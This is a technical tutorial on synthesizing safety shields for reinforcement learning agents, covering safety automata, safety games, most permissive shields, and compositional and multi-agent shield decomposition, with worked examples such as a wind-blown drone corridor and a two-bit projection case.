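# Compositional and factored shield synthesis for multi-property and multi-agent systems

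## What a shield is and why one large shield becomes too big

Shielding keeps a learning agent safe by restricting its actions while it runs. A designer computes the shield in advance from a model of the agent's surroundings and a precise statement of what must never happen. For each state, the shield gives the set of actions that leave the agent able to stay safe, and this set is never empty.

These agents mostly learn by reinforcement learning. The agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, receives a numerical reward, and over many repetitions adjusts its policy (the rule by which it picks actions) to collect more reward. It learns what an action does by trying it, which is much more dangerous in a car than in a board game. Designers can penalize unsafe actions in the reward, but this only discourages them. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025),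 a review in Communications of the ACM, reinforcement learning on its own does not guarantee safety during or after training.

The idea of a shield came from hardware. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) proposed shields for circuits that are too complex to verify or that come from a third party who keeps the source code. The shield watches the circuit's inputs and outputs and corrects an output only when it would break one of a few critical properties. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) added the same kind of component to the learning loop and kept the two original requirements that the shield be correct and interfere as little as possible.

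### From a safety rule to an automaton

A safety property requires that something bad never happens. More precisely, every run that violates it has a bad prefix, a finite opening stretch after which no continuation can satisfy the property. "The tank never runs dry" is a safety property. So is "the drone arrives within 30 minutes", because if the drone hasn't arrived by then, the property is violated whatever happens next. "The drone eventually arrives" is not a safety property, because the drone could still arrive after any finite delay.

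Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a standard language for writing such rules about sequences of time steps. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give the safety part of it by this grammar:

φ ::= ⊤ | ⊥ | p | ¬p | φ ∧ φ | φ ∨ φ | X φ | φ W φ

Here ⊤ and ⊥ are true and false, and p is an elementary statement such as "the valve is open". X φ means that φ holds at the next step. φ W ψ ("weak until") means that φ holds until ψ does, or forever if ψ never comes. "Always φ", written G φ, is short for φ W ⊥. The grammar has no "eventually", and it allows negation only directly in front of an elementary statement, so "eventually" can't be written as "not always not". Zhu, Tabajara and colleagues (2017), in *A Symbolic Approach to Safety LTL Synthesis*, conjectured that an equivalent fragment covers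 every safety property that LTL can express. Arteche and Hermo (2021), in *On the Complexity of Realizability for Safety LTL and Related Subfragments*, give this as an established result, so a designer who stays inside the grammar can still express all of those properties.

Alshiekh and colleagues use a hot-water tank as their running example. To limit wear, its inlet valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The formula for closing is G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)), which means that whenever the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it stays closed for the two steps after that.

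The next step turns the formula into a safety automaton, a finite automaton that reads a run step by step and permanently enters a bad state as soon as the run violates the property. Bloem and colleagues give a small example for the traffic lights where a farm road crosses a highway. It has three rules: the two roads never have green together, both have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and green never passes from one road to the other without a moment of red for both. The automaton has one state each for highway green, farm road green and both red, plus the bad state. The first two rules alone would need no automaton, because they can be checked from the current signals. The third requires memory, because the farm road may turn green after both roads have had red but not directly after the highway has had green.

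Software does this translation automatically, but it can require a lot of computation. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Shields*, a set of lecture slides by Alechina and Logan from Utrecht, gives the size of the automaton as doubly exponential in the length of the formula. This is one reason to shield only a few critical properties rather than the whole specification.

### Solving the safety game

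An automaton by itself detects a violation only once it is irreparable. A car heading for a cliff has to brake long before the edge, so the shield must work out in advance from which states a violation can no longer be prevented.

To do this, the designer pairs each state of the model with each state of the automaton and treats the result as a safety game. In this two-player game, the controlled side tries to stay in safe states forever, whatever the environment does. The game leaves out probabilities, so if a gust of wind is possible in the model, the environment may play it every time. The winning region is the set of states from which the controlled side can stay safe forever.

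A small case shows the computation. A drone flies along a corridor of six cells, and cell 6 is a wall. At each step it moves back one cell, stays, or moves forward one cell, and then the wind pushes it further forward: by 0 or 1 cells if it started the step in cells 1 to 3, and by 1 or 2 cells if it started in cells 4 or 5, where the corridor narrows. The only rule is never to hit the wall, which needs no memory, so the cells themselves serve as the game states. These are the cells in which each action can end:

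| Start | Back | Stay | Forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | not possible | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 2 | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 | 3 or 4 |
| 3 | 2 or 3 | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
| 4 | 4 or 5 | 5 or 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 or 6 | 6 | 6 |

The solver starts with the set of non-wall cells, {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}, and repeatedly removes any cell where every action could lead outside the current set.

1. In cell 5 every action can end in the wall, so cell 5 goes. Cell 4 survives this round, because moving back from it ends in 4 or 5, and both were still in the set.
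2. With cell 5 gone, every action in cell 4 can end outside the set, so cell 4 goes too.
3. In cell 3, moving back ends in 2 or 3, and both remain. Cells 1 and 2 also have such an action. Nothing more goes, and the solver stops.

The winning region is {1, 2, 3}. A drone in cell 4 has hit nothing and can survive the next step, but two strong gusts will put it into the wall whatever it does. In the other three cells, the drone always has an action that keeps it in the region, so it can stay there forever. Solvers can do this removal in time linear in the size of the game graph, as Zhu and colleagues note, but the graph itself can be large.

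The order of moves affects which actions a shield can allow. In this example, the drone chooses its action before the wind blows. If it could sense the gust first, the winning region would be the same, but the drone could also safely stay in cell 3 when the air is calm. A shield built from a model with the wrong order will be either needlessly strict or unsafe.

### The most permissive shield

The shield allows an action exactly when all its possible outcomes lie in the winning region. In cell 1 the drone may stay or move forward, in cell 2 it may move back or stay, and in cell 3 it may only move back.

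For the water tank, Alshiekh and colleagues get a game with 602 states. Their shield prevents the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres, because the valve, once open, stays open for three seconds and may let in 2 litres a second while no water flows out. The level could then rise from 93 litres to 99, but from 94 it could reach 100, which the specification forbids.

Any correct shield for the corridor would allow these actions or a subset of them. For example, a shield that always sent the drone back from cell 2 would be equally safe but stricter. The most permissive shield allows every action that any correct shield would allow. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, state the standard result that this shield is unique and equals the union of all correct shields.

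The union of any two correct shields is also a correct shield. In any state of the winning region, both shields allow only actions that keep the system in the region, because from any state outside it the environment could force a violation. A run that obeys the first shield at one step and the second at the next therefore never leaves the region. Merging all the correct shields in this way gives a single largest one.

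This depends on the property being a safety property. Suppose instead that the drone must eventually deliver a parcel. A rule that lets it hover for at most ten steps before delivering meets this requirement, and so does a rule with any other finite limit. But a combined rule that allows everything any of these rules allows would let the drone hover forever. *Measuring Permissiveness in Parity Games* (2011), which deals with objectives beyond safety, notes that under the usual notions of permissiveness, a most permissive winning strategy need not exist for such objectives.

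A shield for safety properties can therefore meet the demand for minimum interference exactly. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that whenever their shield blocks an action, the model allows an environment in which that action could lead to a violation that no later choice can rule out. The action may still have been safe in the real environment. The real environment may also behave worse than the model allows, and then the guarantee no longer holds. Their construction treats any state in which the environment has departed from the model as winning for the shield, arguing that a shield need only work where the model holds. Alechina and Logan call this a "debatable choice", and a designer who doubts the model has reason to agree.

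### Masking actions or replacing them

In the learning loop, a shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. A masking shield (called a "preemptive shield" or "pre-shield" in the literature) gives the agent the set of allowed actions to choose from. A replacing shield (a "post-posed shield" or "post-shield") lets the agent choose any action, then replaces it with an allowed one if necessary. Both kinds of shield are derived from the same winning region.

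Masking leaves the final choice with the learner, but it needs a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions. Several common algorithms have versions that do. Replacing works with almost any agent, including one whose policy won't be retrained. But when the shield executes a different action from the one the agent proposed, it is unclear which action should get credit for the reward. Alshiekh and colleagues consider two options, penalizing the proposed action or giving it the reward that the substitute earned. With either option, the agent may never stop proposing unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

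A replacing shield also needs a rule for choosing the substitute action. If the drone in cell 2 proposes to move forward, "back" and "stay" are both safe, and the game does not rank them. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) has the user supply the rule as a fallback function. This function might always brake, pick the least risky action, or pick the safe action with the highest value as estimated by the learner.

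Shielding doesn't have to slow learning down. In a demonstration in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a drone had to deliver packages on a grid while a second drone tried to collide with it. The agent with a masking shield never had a collision and converged in a fraction of the time the unshielded agent needed, though the unshielded agent eventually earned a similar reward. The shield had taken over the hard part of the task. But according to the same review, a shield can also hold learning back when the agent would have learned something useful from its mistakes.

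### How the size grows

The corridor has five safe cells and one agent. With several agents, whether one agent's move is safe depends on where the others are and what they do at the same moment. The direct solution is a central shield, a single shield computed over the joint state (every agent's position) and the joint actions (one simultaneous action per agent).

If four agents share a map of 25 cells and each has five actions, there are 25⁴ = 390,625 joint states and 5⁴ = 625 joint actions. The solver then has to classify 244,140,625 state-action pairs, and each additional agent multiplies that number by 125.

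Collisions happen between two agents at a time, so a designer might instead build one small shield for each pair. A pair has 25² = 625 joint states and 5² = 25 joint actions, or 15,625 state-action pairs. Four agents form six pairs, so the six shields have 93,750 state-action pairs in total, about 2,600 times fewer than the central shield has.

| Agents | State-action pairs, central shield | Pair shields | State-action pairs, all pair shields |
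|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15,625 | 1 | 15,625 |
| 3 | 1,953,125 | 3 | 46,875 |
| 4 | 244,140,625 | 6 | 93,750 |
| 6 | about 3.8 trillion | 15 | 234,375 |
| 8 | about 60 quadrillion | 28 | 437,500 |

These figures leave out the environment's moves and the states of the safety automaton, both of which multiply the size of the central game. The automaton can be a serious problem even with a single agent. Ten timing rules, each with a four-state automaton, can produce 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, and the model's states multiply that again. Brorholt and colleagues also describe the computation needed for synthesis as exponential in the number of state variables, whether these belong to many agents or to one complicated machine.

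How many agents a single shield can cover depends on the synthesis tools. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) presented the first shields for multi-agent reinforcement learning, but could not synthesize a central one for more than two agents on its grid maps. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports that by 2025 the state of the art could handle environments with billions of states. By that measure, the four-agent example is now well within reach, and six agents (244 million joint states) probably are too. Eight agents have about 153 billion joint states and are still out of reach, so better tools allow only a few more agents on a very small map.

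Designers can also shrink the model by leaving out anything that doesn't affect safety, such as the temperature or the drone's destination. This often helps a lot, but collision avoidance depends on every agent's position, so the positions must stay in the model.

The remaining option is to split the central shield into component shields, several smaller shields that together replace it. The six pair shields are one such split, and synthesizing them takes far less computation. The agents must still communicate, because each pair shield needs both agents' positions and chosen actions as input. Each agent also belongs to three of the six shields, and these may conflict to the point where one forbids the only moves that another allows.

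## Choosing what to split and when the global guarantee survives

A designer can split a central shield by property, state variable, region or agent, or by a combination of these. Pair shields for agents on a shared map are one example. The best choice depends on what makes the central game large and on what each agent can observe at runtime.

### Four ways to split

Splitting by property gives each rule its own shield. For ten timing rules with four-state automata, the ten separate games total 40 times the size of the model, while a single combined game would be about a million times its size. But each game still contains the whole model, so this split helps little when the model is large because it has many agents. The ten shields also restrict the same actions, so they may conflict.

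Splitting by state variable lets each shield track only the variables its property depends on. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, give the example of tracking fuel reserves separately from avoiding collisions. A drone with 100 possible positions and 50 battery levels has 5,000 states, but separate position and battery shields need only 150 in total. The saving disappears if the battery must last until the drone is back at its charger, because the battery shield then has to track position too.

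Splitting by region gives each part of the map its own shield. In the design by ElSayed-Aly and colleagues, these shields are not tied to particular agents. When an agent crosses a border, it leaves one shield and joins the next, and both shields check the move. This suits large maps where the agents are spread out. Four agents on a map of 100 cells have 100 million joint states. A shield for a region of 25 cells has 26⁴ = 456,976 states if all four agents may be inside at once, counting "elsewhere" as one extra position per agent. If at most two agents can be inside at once, the shield has only 3,851 states.

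Brorholt and colleagues object that this approach brings no significant gain unless very few agents ever interact. *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that neighbouring regional shields do not share information, so they may reject safe moves across the border and leave agents stuck there.

Splitting by agent gives each agent a local shield, which restricts only that agent's actions and uses only what that agent observes. Identical agents can use copies of the same shield. But a local shield must account for anything the other agents might do, so it may forbid many actions that a little coordination would make safe, and sometimes no local shield exists.

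### Cheaper synthesis and execution without communication

A designer may split a shield to reduce the computation needed for synthesis or to let the agents run without communicating. Many methods achieve only one of these aims. Pair shields, for example, take less computation to synthesize but still require the agents to communicate.

Other methods remove run-time communication between agents but don't reduce the work of synthesis. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Yang and Yoshida, 2026) first builds a global machine that filters the joint actions of all agents, then derives a local machine for each agent that needs only that agent's observations. The local machines can be even larger than the global one, because their states are sets of global machine states, and *k* states have 2^*k* subsets. Adalat and colleagues also obtain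 shields that run without communication, but they check these shields on a product of the full environment with one safety automaton per agent.

Brorholt and colleagues achieve both aims by computing each shield from a small model of what its agent observes. For two controlled cars following a third, this cut synthesis time from 78 minutes to 3 seconds. The speedup depends on each agent observing only a small part of the system. If four agents on a map each observe all four positions, every local shield has as many states as the central one, and the solver must still treat the other agents' moves as moves of the environment.

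| Split by | Cheaper synthesis | Execution without communication |
|---|---|---|
| Property | Yes, if the automata make the game large | Not by itself |
| State variable | Yes, if each rule depends on few variables | Only if one agent observes all the variables a shield needs and the shield restricts only that agent |
| Region | Yes, if few agents meet in a region | No, agents in the same region must share information |
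| Agent | Only if each shield comes from a small local model | Yes, if each agent can work out its allowed actions from its own observations |

### What keeps the whole system safe

Component shields keep the whole system safe if they meet five conditions. Adalat and colleagues' soundness theorem for local shields relies on a version of each. The argument is by induction. The system starts in a state that is winning for every shield, and every approved action leads to another such state, so no run violates a local property and the global property also holds.

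The local properties must together imply the global one. Suppose two pumps feed a pipe that bursts above 10 litres a second, and each pump has a shield that limits it to 6. Both shields can enforce their limits while the total flow reaches 12 and the pipe bursts. Limits of 5 and 5 would be safe, and so would 7 and 3. Many sets of local properties can imply the same global one, so the designer has to choose among them.

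Each local model must contain every move that the real system can make, unless another shield provably excludes it. If a robot's model treats a second robot as parked, its shield may let it enter a free cell just as the second robot does. Adding all of the second robot's possible moves to the model fixes this but makes the shield stricter. The designer may leave out only the moves that the second robot's shield has been proven to forbid. Without that proof, each robot's shield could let it enter a crossing on the assumption that the other shield will hold the other robot back, and the two would collide.

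Regional models also need the moves that lead out of the region, so Carr and colleagues include every state the agent can reach in one step from inside. In their example, an agent on a grid sometimes slips and moves two cells instead of one, so the model of each region has to extend two cells past the border. The designer needs to know that a slip can happen, but not how likely it is.

Each shield must track its state correctly. In the corridor example, the drone's winning region is cells 1 to 3. If the drone is in cell 3 but its sensor reports cell 2, the shield will allow it to stay, and the wind may then push it out of the winning region into cell 4.

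When a shield cannot observe the exact state, it can track the belief support, which is the set of all states consistent with the actions and observations so far. After an action *a* and an observation *z*, the new set contains every state that is reachable from the old set by *a* and consistent with *z*. The shield allows only actions that are safe from every state in the set. If the drone may be in cell 2 or cell 3, the only action that is safe from both is to move back. Tracking these sets can require a lot of computation, because the number of possible sets grows exponentially with the number of states. A model with 20 states has more than a million possible sets.

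Every shield must always leave at least one allowed action, and shields that restrict the same agent must leave one in common. If the corridor drone could be in either cell 1 or cell 3, no action is safe in both, because cell 1 allows only staying or moving forward and cell 3 allows only moving back. Yang and Yoshida measured how often this kind of failure occurs with three randomly acting agents on a crowded 4 × 4 grid. Their more permissive shield ran out of allowed actions in 41% of runs when agents could see one cell in each direction, and in 2% when they could see two. None of these runs had a collision.

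Finally, nothing may change an action after the shields have approved it. Suppose the drone is in cell 2 and its collision shield approves staying there. If a later battery shield replaces "stay" with "forward" to reach a charger, the drone may end up in cell 4. Replacing shields carry this risk when they act one after another. Masking shields avoid it if the agent chooses only from actions that all of them allow. A motor controller that limits braking can cause the same problem, but the designer can include a known limit in the model. In one test environment used by Adalat and colleagues, the simulator carries out the agents' moves in random order and cancels any move into an occupied cell. Their model includes these cancellations in the environment's behavior.

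### The projection theorem

Brorholt and colleagues prove that a split by agent can preserve the global guarantee without communication. In their setting, a global state *s* is a list of values, one for each state variable, and agent *i* observes some of these variables. The projection prjᵢ(*s*) keeps only the values that agent *i* observes.

The projected transition system is the local model for agent *i*. Its states are the agent's possible observations, and its actions are the agent's own actions. It has a transition from *o* to *o′* under action *b* whenever the real system has a transition from some *s* to some *s′* under some joint action *a*, where

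prjᵢ(*s*) = *o*, *a*[*i*] = *b* and prjᵢ(*s′*) = *o′*.

Here *a*[*i*] is agent *i*'s part of the joint action. The other agents' actions become part of the environment, so one action by agent *i* may lead to several observations. By construction, the local model contains every move that the real system can make. It may also contain sequences of moves that the real system can't make, because it merges global states that look the same to the agent. These extra sequences may make the shield stricter than necessary, but they can't make it unsafe.

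The designer also has to decide which observations count as safe. Let φ be the set of safe global states, and let φ₁, …, φₙ be the agents' local properties, chosen so that φ is their intersection. The ordinary projection of φᵢ is

prjᵢ(φᵢ) = { prjᵢ(*s*) : *s* ∈ φᵢ }.

It counts an observation as safe if at least one matching global state is safe. The restricted projection is

{ *o* : every *s* with prjᵢ(*s*) = *o* lies in φᵢ }.

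It counts an observation as safe only if all matching global states are safe.

A two-bit example from Brorholt and colleagues shows why the difference matters. Two agents each control one bit, and both bits start at 0. In the first step each agent chooses *z*, which leaves its bit at 0, or *p*, which sets it to 1. Let the bits stay fixed after that. The only unsafe state is (1,1), each agent observes only its own bit, and both agents have the global rule as their local property. The first agent's observations are as follows:

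| Own bit | Matching global states | Ordinary projection | Restricted projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0,0) and (0,1), both safe | Safe | Safe |
| 1 | (1,0) safe, (1,1) unsafe | Safe | Unsafe |

The ordinary projection counts both observations as safe, so a local shield based on it allows both actions. The second agent's shield does the same. If both agents choose *p*, the system reaches (1,1), even though both obeyed their shields.

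With the restricted projection, each shield forbids *p*, so the system stays in (0,0). This is safe, but the local shields allow only one of the four joint actions, while a central shield would allow three. The designer can allow two of those three by using unequal local properties, which let the first agent do anything and require the second to keep its bit at 0. Each property then depends only on what its agent observes, which makes the ordinary and restricted projections identical.

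A local shield for agent *i* is a shield for the projected system that keeps it inside the restricted projection of φᵢ. Let σᵢ(*o*) be the set of actions it allows after observation *o*. To apply this to the whole system, Brorholt and colleagues extend it to joint actions. In global state *s*, the extended shield allows

{ *a* : *a*[*i*] ∈ σᵢ(prjᵢ(*s*)) }.

The extended shield for agent *i* restricts only that agent's actions. The combined shield allows a joint action when all the extended shields allow it, so its allowed joint actions form an action rectangle. The paper's Theorem 1 states that if this combined shield exists, it keeps the whole system inside φ.

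The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose a run under the combined shield starts in a state that is winning in every local game but later reaches a state *s* outside φ. Then *s* lies outside φᵢ for at least one agent *i*.
2. Replace every state in the run with what agent *i* observes, and every joint action with agent *i*'s part of it. Each step is now a transition of the projected system. The local shield allowed each of these actions, because the combined shield allowed the joint action.
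3. The projected run therefore obeys the local shield, and it reaches prjᵢ(*s*). The restricted projection excludes this observation, because at least one matching state, *s* itself, lies outside φᵢ.
4. But the local shield keeps every run that obeys it inside the restricted projection. This is a contradiction, so no such run exists.

Step 3 fails with the ordinary projection. In the two-bit example, the first agent observes the unsafe state (1,1) as 1, and the ordinary projection counts 1 as safe because (1,0) is safe.

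The theorem applies only if all the local shields exist. If they do, and each agent can take its allowed actions whatever the others do, combining the shields causes no conflict, since each restricts a different agent. But Brorholt and colleagues acknowledge that suitable local shields often do not exist. A car in a platoon cannot stop the car behind from hitting it, and after such a crash it can no longer control its distance to the car in front. They solve this by letting a car's shield rely on a guarantee from the shield of the car behind.

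### Testing whether parts are independent

A split loses no safe behaviour if the parts are independent. To test this, a designer can project the safe behaviour onto each part, recombine the results in every possible way, and check whether anything new appears. The two-bit rule fails this test because each bit can be 0 or 1 in a safe state, so recombining them gives all four states, including the unsafe (1,1). A rule requiring both bits to be 0 passes, because recombining gives only (0,0).

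Temporal rules need the same comparison for whole runs. *Specification Decomposition for Reactive Synthesis* (Finkbeiner, Geier and Passing, 2021) develops a version for reactive synthesis, which automatically constructs a program from a temporal-logic specification. The environment sets the program's inputs, and the program sets its outputs, which correspond to an agent's actions. Suppose a specification splits into two parts that share no outputs, and recombining their behaviours gives exactly the behaviours that the original allows. The paper proves that a program for the whole specification then exists if and only if one exists for each part.

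If each of the two parts has a program that satisfies it, the programs can run side by side, because neither sets the other's outputs. If no program can satisfy one of the parts, the environment has a strategy that defeats every program for that part. The same strategy defeats every program for the whole specification, however it sets its other outputs.

For safety rules, the same reasoning applies from every later state, so the most permissive shields for the two parts, running side by side, allow exactly what the most permissive shield for the whole specification would allow. Splitting by property therefore causes no conflicts in this case.

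Finkbeiner and colleagues provide two ways to find such splits. One translates the specification into an automaton, tries different divisions of the outputs, and checks whether the recombined parts accept any new behaviour. This is exact but takes a lot of computation. The other works directly on the formula, rewriting it as a list of requirements joined by "and", then linking any two outputs that appear in the same requirement. Outputs with no direct or indirect link can go into separate parts. This is fast but can miss splits, because it depends on how the formula is written.

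They tried both methods on 346 specifications from an annual synthesis competition, 207 of which had more than one output. The formula method took less than 26 milliseconds on each and split 39 of them. The automaton method split 43, but ran out of time or memory on more than a hundred. Splitting sometimes made synthesis much faster. For one buffer controller, the synthesis tool BoSy found a solution in under 28 seconds after the split, while neither BoSy nor a second tool could solve the original specification within an hour. Splitting could also make synthesis slower on small problems, one of which took BoSy 0.4 seconds whole and 2.2 seconds in parts.

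*A Correct Algorithm for Identifying Independent Variable Sets in Reactive Systems* (Oca, Hermo and Bolotov, 2023) tests whether a set of outputs is independent of the rest using a model checker, a program that decides whether a formula always holds. The algorithm makes two copies of the specification, renaming all the outputs outside the set in one copy and those inside it in the other. The set is independent if the two copies together imply the original.

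Applied to the rule that bits *b*₁ and *b*₂ are never both 1, this gives the following two copies:

G ¬(*b*₁ ∧ *b*₂′) and G ¬(*b*₁′ ∧ *b*₂)

Setting *b*₁ and *b*₂ to 1 and the renamed bits to 0 satisfies both copies but breaks the original rule, so the bits are dependent.

An older algorithm by Antonio Iannopollo uses this test to group outputs that belong together. It starts with one output and, whenever the test fails, adds every output whose value differs from that of its renamed copy in the counterexample. Oca and colleagues show that this can make the groups too large. In their example, *t* or *v* must be on in the step after *p* is true, and *w* or *x* must be on in the step after *p* is false. The specification splits into {*t*, *v*} and {*w*, *x*}, but the older algorithm may group all four outputs because some values in the counterexample differ only by accident. Their corrected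 version always finds groups that cannot be split further.

Assumptions about the environment make independence harder to judge. A part of the specification can depend on an assumption even when the two share no variables, as an example from Finkbeiner and colleagues shows. It has one input *i* and two outputs. The outputs must never be on together, the first must be on exactly when *i* is off, and if *i* stays on forever, the second must too. A program can satisfy all this by making the second output copy *i*. The assumption that *i* stays on forever shares no variable with the requirement on the second output. But without that assumption, the second output would always have to be on, which is impossible once *i* goes off, because the first output must then be on. Wrongly dropping an assumption does not make a shield unsafe, because it only makes the task harder, but it could lead a designer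 to conclude that no shield exists when one does.

For a shield, the specification must also include the physical model. Suppose a tank has an inlet valve that must never let it overflow and a drain valve that must never let it run dry. If the designer writes these as two rules without describing the water level, they share no outputs and will pass a test for independence, even though both valves change the same level. Adding a formula for how the level changes links the two valves, so the formula method keeps them together.

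## Synthesizing a shield from several properties solved one at a time

Finkbeiner and colleagues found in tests that most specifications do not split into independent parts. When rules depend on each other, a designer can still solve them one at a time but must then reconcile the resulting shields.

Kupferman, Piterman and Vardi, in *Safraless Compositional Synthesis* (2006), proposed this approach because designers rarely start with a complete specification, and they add, delete and change rules as they work. Their algorithm checks each new rule alone, then reuses the results to check it together with the old rules. Each state of the combined problem corresponds to one state of each separate problem, and it is lost if either of those states is lost. The paper includes no experiments. Filiot, Jin and Raskin, in *Antichains and Compositional Algorithms for LTL Synthesis* (2011), built a working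 tool on a similar idea. They used safety games because a single most permissive strategy in such a game contains all the ways to win.

### Solve, intersect and solve again

For a specification φ = φ₁ ∧ … ∧ φₙ made up of safety rules, the algorithm has four steps.

1. Turn each rule φᵢ into its own safety automaton.
2. Pair each automaton with the model and solve the game for that rule alone. Keep the most permissive shield. If the initial state of any game lies outside its winning region, stop, because no shield for φ exists either.
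3. Combine the games. A combined state consists of one model state and one state from each automaton. Starting from the initial state, follow only the actions that all the shields allow.
4. Solve the combined game. Remove every combined state in which the shields have no allowed action in common, then keep removing states in which every remaining action could lead to a removed one, as in the corridor example.

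In the states that remain, the actions that can't lead to a removed state form the most permissive shield for φ.

Filiot and colleagues illustrate the last step with two small games. In the initial state, one game's shield allows the actions *o*₁, *o*₂ and *o*₃, and the other's allows only *o*₁ and *o*₂, so *o*₃ is ruled out. After *o*₁, the environment can move to a state in which the two shields have no action in common. Solving the combined game removes this state and therefore also forbids *o*₁, even though each shield allows it on its own, which leaves only *o*₂.

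### Proof that the result is still the most permissive shield

Take two rules; the argument is the same for more. Let σ₁(*s*, *q*₁) be the set of actions that the shield for φ₁ allows when the model is in state *s* and the automaton for φ₁ is in state *q*₁. Define σ₂(*s*, *q*₂) in the same way, and let σ(*s*, *q*₁, *q*₂) be the set that the most permissive shield for φ₁ ∧ φ₂ allows. Then

σ(*s*, *q*₁, *q*₂) ⊆ σ₁(*s*, *q*₁) ∩ σ₂(*s*, *q*₂).

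If σ allows an action *a*, then some strategy starts with *a* and satisfies both rules forever, whatever the environment does. This strategy also wins the game for φ₁ alone. It may depend on *q*₂, which that game does not contain, but it can compute *q*₂ from the run so far. The most permissive shield σ₁ allows the first move of every winning strategy for φ₁, so it allows *a*. By the same reasoning, σ₂ also allows *a*.

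The third step therefore discards only actions that no correct shield for both rules could allow, so every strategy that wins the full combined game also wins the reduced one. Conversely, a strategy that wins the reduced game stays inside both winning regions forever, so it satisfies both rules. The two games have the same winning strategies and therefore the same most permissive shield.

*Compositional Algorithms for Succinct Safety Games* (Brenguier, Pérez and colleagues, 2016) proves a matching result for small games that each contain only the variables their rule depends on. Every state that is winning for the whole specification is also winning in each small game, once the variables irrelevant to that game are ignored.

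The intersection of the shields may still allow too much, as it did with *o*₁. But suppose an agent starting in the initial state and taking only actions in the intersection can never reach a state where the intersection is empty. Let *R* be the set of states it can reach. In every state of *R* the agent has an allowed action, and every allowed action leads to a state in *R*. All these states lie in both winning regions, so no violation occurs and the intersection is a correct shield on *R*. The most permissive shield σ allows everything that a correct shield allows, so it allows the whole intersection. By the inclusion above it allows nothing more, so the two are equal on *R*.

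In that case the designer can skip the last step. The designer also doesn't need to store a table for the combined game, because the small shields can run side by side and the agent can choose from the actions they all allow. The designer still has to search *R* for empty intersections, and *R* can be as large as the full product. If the search finds one, which can happen even in a model with three states, the designer has to solve the combined game.

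### What the split saves

Suppose the model has 100 states and two rules have automata with 3 and 4 states, not counting the bad states. The separate games have 300 and 400 states, and the full product has 100 × 3 × 4 = 1,200 states.

The size of the reduced game depends on how many states the separate solutions rule out. Suppose that, whatever the model state, one of the three automaton states is losing in the first game and one of the four is losing in the second. The winning regions then have 200 and 300 states, and the combined game has at most 100 × 2 × 3 = 600. If 20 of the model states are also losing under one of the rules whatever the automaton state, such as positions too close to a cliff, removing them leaves at most 480 states. But the solver still handles 300 + 400 + 480 = 1,180 states in total, barely fewer than the 1,200 in the unreduced game. With two small rules, solving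 them separately first saves almost nothing unless the designer can skip the combined game.

The difference is much larger for the ten timing rules with four-state automata. On the same 100-state model, their separate games have 4,000 states in total. This is how the size of the combined game depends on what they rule out:

| Losing automaton states in each game | States in the combined game, at most |
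|---|---|
| None of 4 | 104,857,600 |
| 1 of 4 | 5,904,900 |
| 2 of 4 | 102,400 |

Ruling out even one state in four from each separate game makes the combined game about 18 times smaller. But it still grows exponentially with the number of rules, by a factor of three per rule instead of four. The worst case is a set of rules that are easy to satisfy separately but hard to satisfy together, because solving the separate games then rules out very few states.

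### Rules about what must eventually happen

The algorithm needs a most permissive strategy for every rule, but the rule "every request is eventually granted" doesn't have one, for the same reason that the rule that the drone must eventually deliver its parcel doesn't.

Filiot and colleagues get around this by limiting the delay. They translate the formula into a universal co-Büchi automaton, which follows several obligations at once, each on its own branch, and marks states in which an obligation is still open. A run satisfies the formula if no branch passes through marked states infinitely often. They then replace this condition with a stricter one: no branch may pass through marked states more than *K* times. The stricter condition is a safety property, because once a branch has made *K* + 1 such visits, nothing that happens later can repair the violation.

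Suppose the controller can grant a request no earlier than the step after it arrives, and may wait at most *K* steps beyond that. Each fixed *K* has a most permissive strategy, and a larger *K* gives a more permissive one. But there is no largest *K*, and a strategy that combined them all could postpone a grant forever. A most permissive strategy therefore exists only once the designer has fixed *K*.

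The four steps then work as before, provided all the rules use the same *K*. If they fail, a larger *K* may succeed. For example, suppose a second rule forbids grants in two consecutive steps. With *K* = 0, the two rules conflict when requests arrive in consecutive steps, because each request needs a grant in the next step. With *K* = 1, the controller can satisfy both rules by granting in every other step.

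In theory, *K* may have to be enormous. For an automaton with *n* states, Filiot and colleagues prove that if any program satisfies the formula, one can be found with

*K* = 2*n*(*n*^(2*n*+2) + 1),

which is more than 8 million for *n* = 4. In their experiments, *K* never had to exceed 3. Their tool therefore starts with *K* = 0 and increases it. In parallel it checks whether the environment can force a violation, since otherwise it might take forever to discover that a formula is impossible to satisfy.

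A shield built with this method forbids some behaviour that the original rule allows, namely delays longer than *K*. Increasing *K* makes the shield more permissive but also makes the game larger, because the game keeps a counter with *K* + 3 possible values for each automaton state. With ten automaton states, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations of counter values for *K* = 0 and about 60 million for *K* = 3.

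The "antichains" in the paper's title store these combinations compactly. If the controller can win with two counters at 2 and 3, it can also win with any lower values, so the tool stores only the highest winning combinations. Each counter can go down to −1, meaning that no branch is in that state, so the entry (2, 3) represents 20 combinations. This often saves a lot of memory and time, but not always. Filiot and colleagues prove that one basic step of solving the game in this form has no polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP.

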